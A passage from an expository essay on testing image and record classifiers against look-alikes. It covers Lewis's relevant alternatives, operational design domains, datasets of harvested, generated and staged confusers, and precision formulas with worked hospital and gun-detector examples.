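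Lewis restricts the rule in two ways. A possibility admitted only for its resemblance can't be used to admit another, because enough small steps of resemblance can lead from anything to anything. We may add flutes because they resemble clarinets, but we can't then add curtain rods because they resemble flutes. He also excludes resemblance in the person's evidence, because otherwise every perfect illusion would be relevant. He concedes that this exception is ad hoc, but a tester needs it too. Every look-alike resembles the target in the detector's input, so if that were enough, the list would never end. Flutes belong on the list because people bring them to school in the same way as clarinets.

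Reports and complaints are another source of candidates. Under Lewis's Rule of Attention, a possibility becomes relevant as soon as we attend to it, because we are then no longer ignoring it. He uses this to explain why sceptics temporarily succeed. Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, call it the bad news in his solution, since we lose knowledge once we start thinking about far-fetched errors. Lewis expects some readers to reply that attention alone can't make a possibility relevant, and he calls the disagreement a standoff.

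For a test list, the critics' version works better, because otherwise anyone could lengthen the list by imagining look-alikes. When someone reports a look-alike, the team should have to investigate it, and should add it to the list if it occurs in the deployment environment, could easily occur there, or resembles something that does. An investigation can also show that the person reported the wrong thing. In Lewis's example, somebody suspects the butler because of his criminal record and then learns that the record belonged to the previous butler. The false gun alarm at Kenwood High School may be a similar case. If the position of the student's hand caused the alarm, a test with a hundred crisp bags on tables would miss the problem.

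None of this settles how unlikely a look-alike must be before a team can leave it out. Lewis thinks the answer may depend on the stakes, because we can properly ignore few possibilities when a mistake would be disastrous. But even jurors in a murder trial can ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. Stine also observes that we apply stricter standards in court than in the street. A detector whose alarms bring armed police into a school must therefore tell apart more look-alikes than a classifier that sorts holiday photographs.

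### Operational design domains

Engineers who build automated vehicles draw a similar line. They first write down an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work. It might cover motorways in daylight and leave out snow. The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or software can't cope with something on the road. A triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour. A life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van would be one if it made a car brake hard in fast traffic. Engineers following the standard have to look for such conditions, assess the ones they find, and reduce the risk from those they haven't found. They also have to consider how drivers can be expected to misuse the system.

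In engineering terms, a look-alike is a triggering condition for a false alarm, and "here" is the operational design domain. Unlike Henry, who can't choose what stands beside the road, a manufacturer can choose its design domain, and a narrower domain shortens the list of look-alikes the system must tell apart. Narrowing the domain is reasonable if something enforces the limit. For example, software can stop a driver from switching on automated driving away from a motorway. But the instruction "use only where there is no SARS" gives a hospital little protection, because the staff may not discover that SARS has arrived until the detector has already mislabelled several patients.

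### A list for the Covid detector

The following list is an example for a detector that reads chest scans at a general hospital. A radiologist would need to check it against the hospital's records.

| Candidate | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and other viral pneumonias | Yes | They occur every winter and can also cause hazy patches in both lungs. |
| Fluid in the lungs from heart failure | Yes | It is common among hospital patients and can cause a similar haze. |
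| Lung damage from an earlier Covid infection | Yes | It can remain visible long after the infection has gone. |
| Lung inflammation caused by cancer drugs | Yes, if the hospital treats cancer | It is uncommon overall but may be concentrated in a few wards. |
| MERS | Only if the hospital receives patients from places where it circulates | Travel gives it a way in. |
| SARS | Not at present | It has not circulated since 2004. One confirmed new case would be enough to add it. |
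| A disease nobody has described | No | There is no particular reason to expect it, and no scans exist. |
| Scans edited to fool the detector | No, unless somebody has a motive and access | An attack needs an attacker. |

At the invented Hospitals A and B, SARS would be on the list because some of the patients have it. At a real hospital whose list includes MERS, looking like MERS on a scan would not be enough to add SARS, because Lewis excludes that kind of resemblance, and there is currently no comparable reason to add it.

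A reasonable list can still turn out to be wrong. In the summer of 2019, a team testing a detector for viral pneumonia would have left out Covid because nobody had described it yet. Under the Rule of Actuality, though, Covid became relevant at each hospital when its first Covid patient arrived, whether or not anyone there had heard of the disease. The team should therefore record its exclusions and the reasons for them, so that somebody can notice when a reason stops being true.

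### How large is "here"?

Asking whether a look-alike occurs "here" is useful only if the tester knows how large an area "here" covers. Goldman wonders whether Henry would have a problem if there were no facades in his district but some in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single facade but no longer did. Stine says that these facades are probably not relevant, but that the situation isn't so clear. Neither gives a distance at which facades stop mattering.

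Even the verdict that Henry does not know may be less secure than Goldman assumed. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge may never have consistently excluded Henry's case before philosophers began to shape it. *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* reports that members of the public still tend to say that people in such cases know.

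Whether Henry counts as knowing that he is looking at a barn depends on how large an area "here" covers. Suppose all the facades are in the north of the district and Henry is driving through the south. He doesn't know if "here" means the district, but he does if it means the stretch of road he can see. In Goldman's original case, where the facades are along his road, he still knows if "here" means a single field with one real barn and no facades. If "here" is large enough, a few film sets could mean that nobody on a whole continent knows that they are looking at a barn. Theories based on safety, which require that an answer could not easily have been wrong, must similarly decide which possibilities are close enough to matter.

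For a detector, the share of look-alikes depends on which population is counted. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, and in 100 of them cancer drugs have inflamed the lungs in a way that looks like Covid. Ninety of the 100 are in a cancer ward of 500 patients. Look-alikes then make up 1% of patients in the whole hospital, 18% in the ward and about 0.1% in the rest of the hospital.

The next table applies Rule 1 and Rule 2 to these patients. It assumes that 5% of patients in each part of the hospital have Covid, and that each rule accepts the inflamed lungs as often as it accepts SARS, which is 90% of the time for Rule 1 and 9% for Rule 2.

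| | Cancer ward | Rest of hospital | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Look-alikes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Look-alike share | 18% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Precision of Rule 1 | 22% | 82% | 72% |
| Errors made by Rule 1 | 86 | 123 | 209 |
| Errors made by Rule 2 | 14 | 139 | 153 |

All three precision figures are correct, but a doctor on the cancer ward who had heard only that 72% of alarms are right would be badly misled, because about four in five alarms on that ward are false. The better rule also depends on the boundary. Rule 2 makes fewer errors on the ward and in the hospital as a whole, while Rule 1 makes fewer outside the ward.

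The look-alike share also needs a defined time period. If most of a hospital's influenza patients arrive in the same six weeks, the yearly share will be far too low for those weeks and too high for the rest of the year. Similarly, whether Goldman's facade that once stood in Sweden counts as a look-alike depends partly on how far back we look.

### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

A critic can object that relevance is arbitrary if it depends on the boundary and nothing in the situation determines the boundary. A company selling the detector could quote the 82% and an opponent the 22%, and both would have counted correctly. Philosophers of probability call a general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. Any patient belongs to many groups, such as a ward, a hospital and an age group, and the look-alike share can differ between them.

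Goldman is attracted to the view that, even for knowledge, a person's circumstances don't fix a single correct set of alternatives, although his analysis stays officially neutral on it. That view makes it hard to give a definite answer about whether Henry knows. It matters less to a tester, because once someone has drawn a boundary, there is a definite number of look-alikes inside it. Lewis similarly says that the important questions for jurors are how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and whether to convict, not whether they can truly be said to know.

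You can often draw the boundary by looking at the decision that depends on the test. If the hospital has to use one rule for every patient, the relevant group is the whole hospital, and Rule 2 is better because it makes 153 errors while Rule 1 makes 209. If each ward can have its own rule, the hospital can use Rule 2 on the cancer ward and Rule 1 elsewhere, for a total of 137 errors. A doctor deciding whether to move a cancer patient into a Covid ward needs the figure for cancer patients. The company may quote the 82% if the hospital actually switches the detector off on the cancer ward, since the ward is then outside the operational design domain.

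The stakes help the tester decide how small a share of look-alikes still deserves attention and how to weigh the two kinds of error, but not whether to draw the line around a ward or a hospital. Counting errors equally, as the table does, is wrong if a false alarm leads staff to put a cancer patient with weak immunity among people who have Covid. The ten look-alikes outside the cancer ward might then matter a good deal, although they are only 0.1% of the patients there.

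Several people often rely on the same test to make different decisions. No single boundary suits a ward doctor, a hospital's buyer and a national regulator, so it's better to report the look-alike share and precision for each group that someone has to decide about. The team should choose these groups before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

Smaller groups are not always more informative. In a group of one patient, the look-alike share is either 0% or 100%, and finding out which would require the diagnosis that the detector is supposed to help with. Small samples also give uncertain estimates. If 2 patients in a sample of 20 are look-alikes, the observed share is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. In the cancer ward, 90 look-alikes among 500 patients are enough to show that the share is far above the hospital's 1%.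 Dividing the ward by age, drug and week of treatment might reveal further differences, but many of the groups would be too small to give reliable estimates.

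## Collecting and making look-alikes for a test

Once a team has a list of look-alikes, it needs images of them. Hospital A's 10 SARS patients are too few for a useful test, and a school may have no footage of a clarinet held at shoulder height. The team can search existing images or make new ones, but each method makes some kinds of look-alike easier to get than others.

### Harvesting a detector's own false alarms

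The most direct method is to run the detector on many real images and keep those that cause confident false alarms. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a test this way for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. Their detectors had learned 80 everyday categories, such as horse and clock, from COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs.

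They ran one of these detectors, EfficientDet-D7, on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs with labels for 600 categories. They kept an image if the detector was more than 80% confident about an object and that spot was labeled as a different object or not labeled at all. This gave them 43,860 candidates.

Some of the candidates were not mistakes, because the OpenImages labels are incomplete. A photograph of a horse and a pig may have a box only for the pig, so a correct detection of the horse would look like a false alarm. Five annotators checked each image and decided by majority vote whether the detector was wrong. They also rejected objects that were blurry, partly hidden or shown only in a picture, such as on a billboard. This left only 7,934 images (18.1%). The detector's mistakes in these images included labelling a shark as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock and a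 moth as an umbrella.

Lau and colleagues then tested seven detectors on these images. They scored each one by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and summarises a detector's precision across sensitivity settings and categories. The scores in the last column of the table exclude alarms on objects outside the 80 categories.

| Detector | COCO validation images | Harvested images | Harvested images, unfamiliar objects ignored |
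|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost 74.5% of its score. About a third of that loss disappears when alarms on unfamiliar objects don't count. The rest comes from familiar categories, where the detector might label a car as a motorcycle, for example.

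To see what EfficientDet-D7 relied on, the researchers swapped random patches inside each box until the object's shape was barely recognisable. The detector's confidence fell only modestly, and it still labelled the shark as an aeroplane. It seems to have relied more on texture and small parts, such as a fin that resembles a tail, than on overall shape. In a separate experiment with Mask R-CNN, replacing the background also made little difference. Background cues might have helped here, since aeroplanes are rarely underwater, although they misled the Covid detectors in DeGrave's study.

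Many of the harvested images are of kinds that COCO has few of. COCO's photographs came from searches related to its 80 categories, and "fish" isn't one of them, so it contains few underwater scenes.

Test images harvested with one model are biased towards that model's mistakes. EfficientDet-D7 beats EfficientDet-D4 by 4.1 points on COCO but trails it by 1.4 on the harvested images, perhaps because Lau and colleagues chose those images for D7's errors. They also conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones, partly because D7 scores about the same as Faster R-CNN, but the selection alone could have made those scores similar. Still, the other six detectors lost between 36% and 72% of their scores, so the images are difficult for them too.

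A harvest of false alarms can't provide an acceptance rate either. Suppose a gun detector raises an alarm on 40 of 1,000 frames that show a clarinet. Its acceptance rate for clarinets is 4%, but if the team keeps only the 40 false alarms, the rate in its test set will be 100%. The team should use the harvest to learn that clarinets are a problem, then collect clarinet frames without looking at the detector's output. If the team retrains the detector on the harvested images, it will need new ones for the test.

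Running the detector costs little, and most of the money goes to paying people to check its alarms. Searching a collection this way can't find look-alikes that the collection doesn't contain, however large the budget. For example, footage from before a school started its band won't include look-alikes such as band instruments.

### Choosing categories the detector never learned

A team can also start from categories that were absent from training. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built such a test, ImageNet-O, for networks trained on the 1,000 categories in the usual version of ImageNet. They removed those categories from a larger version, ImageNet-22K, and kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the removed categories. They then picked 2,000 good ones by hand.

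Earlier tests of this kind used random noise or pictures of textures, which a program might recognise as unusual from simple image statistics. ImageNet-O and the familiar images come from two versions of ImageNet that were collected in the same way, so a network can't easily tell them apart by photographic style.

A network should be less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well confidence separates the two groups, on a scale where perfect separation scores 100% and guessing scores about 16.67%. ResNet-34 scored 16.0%, ResNet-152 18.0% and the larger ResNeXt-101 20.5%. The images had been selected using ResNet-50, so these low scores show that its mistakes carried over to other networks.

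However, the filter removed every image on which ResNet-50 was suitably unsure, so these scores are for difficult unfamiliar images and may be much worse than scores for typical ones.

A team that wants an acceptance rate can choose whole categories by meaning and keep all their images, easy or hard. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one such set, ImageNet-20, which consists of 20 categories close in meaning to the ten in a companion set. This method takes little work when the images are already labelled, but things with similar meanings don't always look alike. Anyone listing look-alikes for an elephant would probably include a rhinoceros, which did fool EfficientDet-D7, but few people would list a shark for an aeroplane. ImageNet-O also includes pictures of verdigris, the green coating on old copper, which is not obviously close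 in meaning to any everyday object.

### Choosing look-alikes by resemblance

People can search for look-alikes directly. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built *Same or Not?* from pairs of photographs of household products in Amazon reviews. The task is to say whether both photographs show the same object. To find different objects that are hard to tell apart, they selected candidates for each object with CLIP, a network that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. Annotators then discarded the candidates that were too easy. One remaining pair shows two white vases with slightly different shapes.

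The researchers tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Half of the test pairs showed the same object, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 92.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 89.1%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL 3B 70.4%. Another small model, PerceptionLM 3B, scored 46.9%. In a harder version, models had to count how many of three pictures matched a reference. GPT-4o's score fell to 71.2% and Qwen's to 29.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across both versions, GPT-4o scored 81.7%, while four people who each answered 20 questions averaged 90.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

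Accuracy on such pairs combines two kinds of error. A model that always answers "same" and one that always answers "different" would both score 50%, although the first accepts every look-alike and the second accepts none. A team using pairs should therefore report the acceptance rate for different-object pairs separately.

Marsili and colleagues also measured how much look-alikes contribute to training. They trained one copy of Qwen on 250,000 pairs that included look-alikes, and another on a version that replaced the look-alikes with random objects, so a mug might be paired with a fan. On new household objects, the first copy scored 65.3% and the second 51.1%, compared with 50.1% for the untrained model. Training with random objects barely helped the model tell similar household objects apart, although it helped more on other subjects, such as birds.

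Choosing pairs by hand takes a lot of work. The researchers got 561,000 pairs from 22,157 images by using each image about 50 times on average, so the pairs provide much less independent evidence than the same number of pairs with no repeated images would. Human judgement also limits what the method can find. An annotator who thinks that a shark and an aeroplane are too easy to tell apart will discard the pair, even if the detector confuses them.

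Software can do the whole selection with less effort. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, used two rules to find images that might lead a model to report an object that isn't there. The first used CLIP to find images that closely matched the phrase "A photo of" followed by the object's name, but whose labels didn't include the object. For the second, the researchers counted which objects appear together in COCO, then chose images that lacked an object but contained others that often appear with it. An example would be a kitchen without a frying pan.

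Across 29 models, average accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 62.4% on easy items to 51.9% on these hard negatives. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on the hard negatives. On counting questions, the average rose from 24.3% on easy items to 29.5% on hard negatives. Min and colleagues suggest that counting scores were already so close to guessing that they had little room to fall.

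A kitchen without a frying pan may contain nothing that looks like one. A model that reports a frying pan there is relying on a background cue, not mistaking a look-alike for a pan. The 51.9% combines images chosen by both rules, so we can't tell from it how much each fault contributes. A team that uses both rules should score the images from each rule separately.

CLIP may also measure similarity differently from the detector. If CLIP gives clarinets and rifles very different numbers, its shortlist for "rifle" will leave out clarinets, even if the detector accepts nearly all of them as rifles.

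### Making look-alikes

When no suitable images exist, a team can generate them. Marsili and colleagues used DreamBooth, a method that adapts an image generator to a particular object, with three to five photographs of each object. Annotators discarded images that didn't resemble the object or that they couldn't tell apart from it. This added 5,288 images to the collection and cost much less than finding more real pairs.

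The generated objects looked right overall, but Marsili and colleagues list errors in the colour and shape of parts, in texture, and in brand names and logos. One copy of a loudspeaker lacked the original's red logo. Such errors come from the generator, and real products may differ in other ways. Similarly, a generator asked for something close to a Covid scan might blur the ribs, which SARS doesn't do, so testing a detector on that image would reveal little about how it treats SARS. DeGrave's altered x-rays have the same limitation, because they weren't scans of real patients with another disease.

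A team can also set up physical look-alikes, as radar engineers do. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from radar echoes, and military researchers use it to recognise vehicles. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes their standard collection, MSTAR, which contains images of ten types of vehicle, along with separate images of empty ground and of look-alike vehicles, called confusers.

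In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) divide vehicle types into three groups. The system is trained to identify ten types, the mission targets, and to reject three others, the in-library confusers. The remaining types, the out-of-library confusers, appear only in the test. Holding whole types out of training lets the researchers test whether learning to reject some confusers helps the system reject others.

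Real radar images are expensive, and each extra vehicle, viewing angle or operating condition multiplies the number needed. Flynn and colleagues therefore add simulated images made from 3D models. They use these only for training and test on real images alone, because the simulated ones don't match real measurements perfectly. It would also make sense to use generated look-alikes only for training and to test on real ones.

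Staging lets a team change one thing at a time. To test a gun detector, the team could have an actor walk down a corridor with a replica rifle, then with a clarinet held the same way. Using the same corridor matters because a system may recognise the place instead of the object. Shaya (2026) demonstrated this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by blanking out the middle of every MSTAR radar image, leaving only a narrow border of ground. A network trained on these borders named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

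A newer radar collection, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of vehicle in several places but has the same problem. With the vehicle hidden, accuracy was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. When Shaya tested networks in places they hadn't trained on, the background became misleading, and a network given whole images was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for one given only the vehicle.

Shaya's networks identified vehicles and did not have to reject look-alikes, but a staged test could fail in a similar way. If a team films every clarinet in the music room and every replica gun in the gym, a detector could pass by telling the rooms apart. The team can check for this by covering the objects and seeing whether the detector still responds differently to the two groups.

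Viewing angles need the same care. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15° from the nearest one in training, average accuracy was 57%. At a 45° difference, it was 26%. Shaya also trained a network with images from the test angle for all but a few types of vehicle. At the 45° difference, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle. The network classified most images of those few as types that did have training images from that angle. A school should therefore film clarinets and replica guns from the same positions, at the height of its cameras.

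Staging is slow and expensive, and it covers only the cases somebody thought of. Actors may not hold a clarinet the way a bored student does. Nobody can stage a disease, so a hospital that needs SARS scans has to find ones that are more than twenty years old. A detector might reject those because of differences in the scanner rather than in the lungs.

### Checking the images before use

A few wrong labels can badly distort an acceptance rate. Suppose a team collects 1,000 images as look-alikes, but 50 of them are really targets. If the detector accepts 1% of look-alikes and 95% of targets, it will accept about 57 of the images, and the team will report an acceptance rate of 5.7% instead of the true 1%. Harvesting makes this worse, because if the team keeps only the images that raised an alarm, about 48 of the 57 will be targets that the detector correctly recognised.

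*In or Out?* (2023) reports that many methods for spotting unfamiliar images work better than researchers had thought. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images in earlier tests contained familiar objects, so the tests counted some correct decisions as failures. The paper introduces a cleaner set, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 categories, each inspected by hand.

Even good source data need checking. Min and colleagues chose well-annotated collections, but only about 20,000 of more than 26,000 questions remained after three annotators had reviewed each one. Marsili and colleagues had to find products that Amazon listed twice, since two photographs of the same product could otherwise have been labelled "different". For a Covid detector, the labels should come from laboratory tests where possible, because a radiologist reading the same scan may make the same mistake as the program.

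Some images may not show any difference between a target and a look-alike, so the team should ask people to tell them apart using exactly what the detector receives. These people need the relevant training. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a trained and experienced eye can see the subtle differences between radar images of this kind.

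It's better to put images that people can't tell apart in a separate group than to delete them. Lau and colleagues removed blurry and partly hidden objects, which ensured that the remaining errors were due to the detectors. But a school's cameras will record many such objects, and the school needs to know how often they cause alarms.

Finally, the team should check whether any of the test images were in the detector's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a network trained on ImageNet-22K, because its images came from that dataset. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, so Shaya warns against dividing them randomly between training and test sets. The official ATRNet-STAR split behind the 63.3% result divides them randomly, which may explain part of that score. Teams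 can avoid this problem by keeping all images of one object, or all scans of one patient, on the same side of the split.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of a large commercial model. Marsili and colleagues took some of their test questions from public collections of bird and landmark photographs, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. New photographs that the testers keep private are safer, but the model may still have trained on other pictures of the same kind of object, such as clarinets. If so, the test is still valid, but clarinets are in-library confusers (look-alikes of a kind the model saw in training), and a low acceptance rate for them is little evidence that the model would reject an instrument it has never seen.

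## Measuring acceptance and calculating precision in a new place

Once a team has checked its test images, it can run the detector separately on the targets, the look-alikes and everything else, and record an acceptance rate for each. If it also knows the mix of things in a new place, it can calculate the precision to expect there before anyone installs the detector.

Let T, L and O be the shares of targets, look-alikes and everything else in the new place, and let t, l and o be the detector's acceptance rates for them. (In the earlier formula for the error rate, t stood for a share. Here small letters always stand for acceptance rates.) Then

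precision = (t × T) / (t × T + l × L + o × O)

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that cause a true alarm, and the bottom is the share that cause any alarm. For Rule 1 at Hospital B, the fraction is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.09 + 0.0085), or 33%, which matches the figure from counting patients there.

The precision calculation needs a separate term for each kind of look-alike. If a detector accepts 90% of SARS images and 20% of influenza images, a single combined rate will be right only where the two diseases occur in the same proportion as in the test. The rates also depend on the detector's sensitivity setting, so a team that changes the setting has to measure them again.

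The formula accounts for a change in the mix but not in the images. DeGrave's Covid detectors lost half their predictive performance on x-rays from new hospitals, and reweighting the old results would not have predicted that. A team should therefore image at least a small sample of each group with the new place's own cameras or scanners, and check that the acceptance rates hold.

### The break-even share

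A buyer may know the lowest precision they can work with, but not how common look-alikes are. They can then use the formula to calculate how high the look-alike share can go before precision falls below that minimum.

Suppose precision must be at least 80%, which allows one false alarm for every four true ones. With 5% of patients infected, Rule 1 raises 475 true alarms in 10,000 scans, so it can raise at most about 119 false ones. If there were no SARS patients, the 9,500 people without Covid would cause 95 false alarms, leaving room for about 24 more. Each SARS patient who replaces an ordinary patient adds 0.89 false alarms on average (0.90 minus 0.01). The limit is therefore about 27 SARS patients in 10,000, or 0.27%.

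For any minimum precision p, the break-even share is

L* = (t × T × (1 − p) / p − o × (1 − T)) / (l − o)

If L* is negative, the detector can't reach a precision of p at that share of targets, however rare the look-alikes are. With 5% of patients infected, Rule 1 can't reach 90%, because its precision is 83% even when there are no SARS patients.

The next table gives the precision of Rule 1 and Rule 2 over a range of shares, again with Covid at 5%.

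| SARS patients | Precision of Rule 1 (finds 95% of Covid) | Precision of Rule 2 (finds 90% of Covid) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| 0.1% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.3% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| 1% | 72.1% | 81.4% |
| 3% | 56.8% | 79.1% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 72.0% |
| 30% | 14.7% | 57.3% |

A buyer should ask for a table or curve like this instead of a single score. A supplier who tested both rules at Hospital A would report 82% for each, and the buyer could not tell from that score that Rule 2's precision stays above 80% until SARS patients reach about 2.2%, eight times Rule 1's limit.

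The table has to include the hit rates, because precision leaves out the 25 extra Covid patients whom Rule 2 misses in every 10,000 scans.

A precision figure also holds for only one share of targets, so the supplier should publish the acceptance rates too and let buyers calculate precision with their own figures.

A buyer who can't estimate the look-alike share precisely can still use the break-even share. Judging whether a hospital has more or fewer than 27 SARS patients in 10,000 is easier than estimating how many it has, and staff can refine the estimate once the detector is running.

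### How many images a test needs

A random sample from the place where people will use a detector is a poor test of how it handles look-alikes. If look-alikes make up 0.1% of the images there, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none. The detector's score would then contain no information about look-alikes.

Enlarging the test makes the estimate of the acceptance rate more precise, but only slowly. Hospital A's 10,000 scans include only 10 SARS patients, and Rule 1 accepts nine of them. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 60% to 98%, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

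Whether ten images are enough depends on the decision. At Hospital B, an acceptance rate of 60% would mean a precision of 41%, and a rate of 98% would mean 31%, so ten images are enough to show that most alarms there will be false. If Rule 1 accepted 90 of 100 SARS images, the interval for the acceptance rate would narrow to between 83% and 94%, and the precision at Hospital B would be between 32% and 34%.

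Showing that a detector rejects look-alikes takes many more images than showing that it accepts them. A school that wants 95% confidence that a gun detector accepts fewer than 1% of clarinets needs to test about 300 clarinets with none accepted, because a detector that accepts 1% would still reject 299 in a row about 5% of the time. If the detector accepts one, the test needs about 473 clarinets in total.

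Even a detector that meets the standard will often fail such a test. One that accepts 0.5% of clarinets has only a 22% chance of rejecting 300 in a row. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than the standard should plan for a larger sample and fix the sample size in advance. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop when the results look good.

If clarinets appear in 0.1% of the camera images, collecting 300 examples by random sampling would take about 300,000 images. Staging or searching for 300 examples takes far less work. They have to be separate cases, though, because 300 frames of one student with one clarinet provide little more evidence than a single frame.

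Some standards are too strict for any such test to verify. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) considers a system that processes ten images a second. To meet the least strict hourly failure rate used in aviation, one failure in 1,000 hours, it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. To show that it did, a team would have to test it on about 108 million independent images without an error, by the same arithmetic as for the clarinets.

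### Sampling each group separately

The remedy is to test a chosen number of images from each group, measure each group's acceptance rate, and then put the groups' real shares into the formula. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and reweighting.

For example, a team might test Rule 1 on 1,000 images each of Covid, SARS and everyone else. The detector accepts 950, 900 and 10 of them. The precision within the test is 950 out of 1,860, or 51%, but this figure doesn't apply to either hospital, because it would change if the team had collected 500 SARS images instead of 1,000. Weighting the same counts by each group's share at Hospital A gives a precision of 82%, and using Hospital B's shares gives 33%.

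With so many SARS images, the team might forget about the ordinary ones. Ten acceptances in 1,000 ordinary images give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the acceptance rate. This uncertainty hardly matters at Hospital B, where precision stays between 31% and 33% over the whole interval. But ordinary patients make up 95% of patients at Hospital A, and precision there could be anywhere from 72% to 89%. Before installing Rule 1 at Hospital A, the team would do better to test more ordinary patients than more SARS patients.

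Reweighting can't correct for a badly chosen sample within a group. If all the SARS images show advanced disease, the measured acceptance rate will be the rate for advanced SARS, whatever weight the team gives it. The "everything else" group therefore needs a random sample from the new place, since nobody knows in advance which ordinary things the classifier will wrongly accept.

### Random non-targets make a system look better than it is

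Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how much the choice of non-targets matters. The data are company records rather than images, but the calculation is the same. The task is to decide whether two supplier records belong to the same corporate family, such as a parent company and its subsidiary. The targets are pairs from the same family, and the look-alikes are unrelated pairs that have something in common.

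For each true pair, the benchmark includes three false ones. One is random, one has names that share a distinctive word, and one shares a blocking key. Blocking is a quick first pass that selects the pairs worth comparing, since the 114,230 organisations in the data would otherwise make over 6.5 billion pairs. The pairs that share a blocking key are therefore the ones a matching program receives in use.

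One method compares the three-letter sequences in the two names and gives more weight to rare ones. It accepted 0.0% of the random false pairs, 4.6% of those with a distinctive word in common and 3.2% of those with the same blocking key. A small neural network accepted 0.0%, 6.5% and 2.6% of the same three groups. If the benchmark had contained only random false pairs, both methods would have seemed to make no false matches.

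We can also use these figures to check the precision formula against a measured result. A quarter of the pairs are true, and the three-letter method accepts 67.3% of them. It accepts 2.6% of the false pairs, averaged over the three equal groups. The formula gives a precision of 89.6%, the same as Gupta reports.

Few users will get that precision, because true pairs are much rarer in practice. One of the blocking schemes Gupta tested proposed 1,534,063 pairs and included 68.7% of some 14,000 true links, so fewer than 10,000 of its pairs were true. If the three-letter method accepted 3.2% of the rest, it would accept about 49,000 false pairs. Even if it also accepted every true pair, only about one in six accepted pairs would be true. A user could choose a stricter threshold but would lose some true pairs.

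Gupta also warns against comparing groups by F1, a score that combines precision and hit rate. Among pairs with identical names, 97.3% were true, and a program that accepted every pair would have scored 98.6 out of 100. Among pairs with different names that shared a distinctive word, 10.2% were true, and the same program would have scored 18.5. The program behaves identically in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from their mix of true and false pairs. Comparing acceptance rates avoids this problem.

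### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors have known about a version of this problem for decades. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many tests had excellent results at first but later proved to be of little use. One of their examples was the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test that had raised hopes for detecting bowel cancer.

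Much of their answer was that the early studies had used too narrow a range of people. Researchers often compare patients who are plainly ill with volunteers who are plainly healthy. But doctors order the test for people with symptoms. Some have a mild or early form of the disease, and others have a different disease with similar effects. Researchers now call the resulting distortion spectrum bias.

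Medical textbooks describe a test by its sensitivity (the hit rate) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears). Unlike precision, these two figures don't depend on how common the disease is, but only as long as the mix of people within each group, those with the disease and those without, stays the same. Covid is equally common at Hospitals A and B, yet Rule 1's specificity is 98.9% at one and 89.6% at the other.

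The precision formula splits people without the disease into look-alikes and everyone else, which accounts for changes in that mix but not for changes in the mix of targets. A detector that finds 95% of severe Covid cases may find far fewer mild ones, so a hit rate measured on severe cases would be wrong in a place with more mild ones. The team should therefore check the range of its targets as carefully as the range of its look-alikes.

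Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that the people who establish the true diagnosis should not know the test result, because they might otherwise lean towards agreeing with it. Similarly, someone who labels whether an image shows a gun should not know whether the detector raised an alarm.

### Searching the sky for gravitational lenses

Astronomers have measured the gap between test and use on a large scale. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy behind it into arcs or a ring. Lenses are rare, and other galaxies can resemble them. According to *AgileLens* (2026), one network's false alarms were mainly galaxies with a similar structure, such as barred spirals, which have a bright centre and may appear to have a ring.

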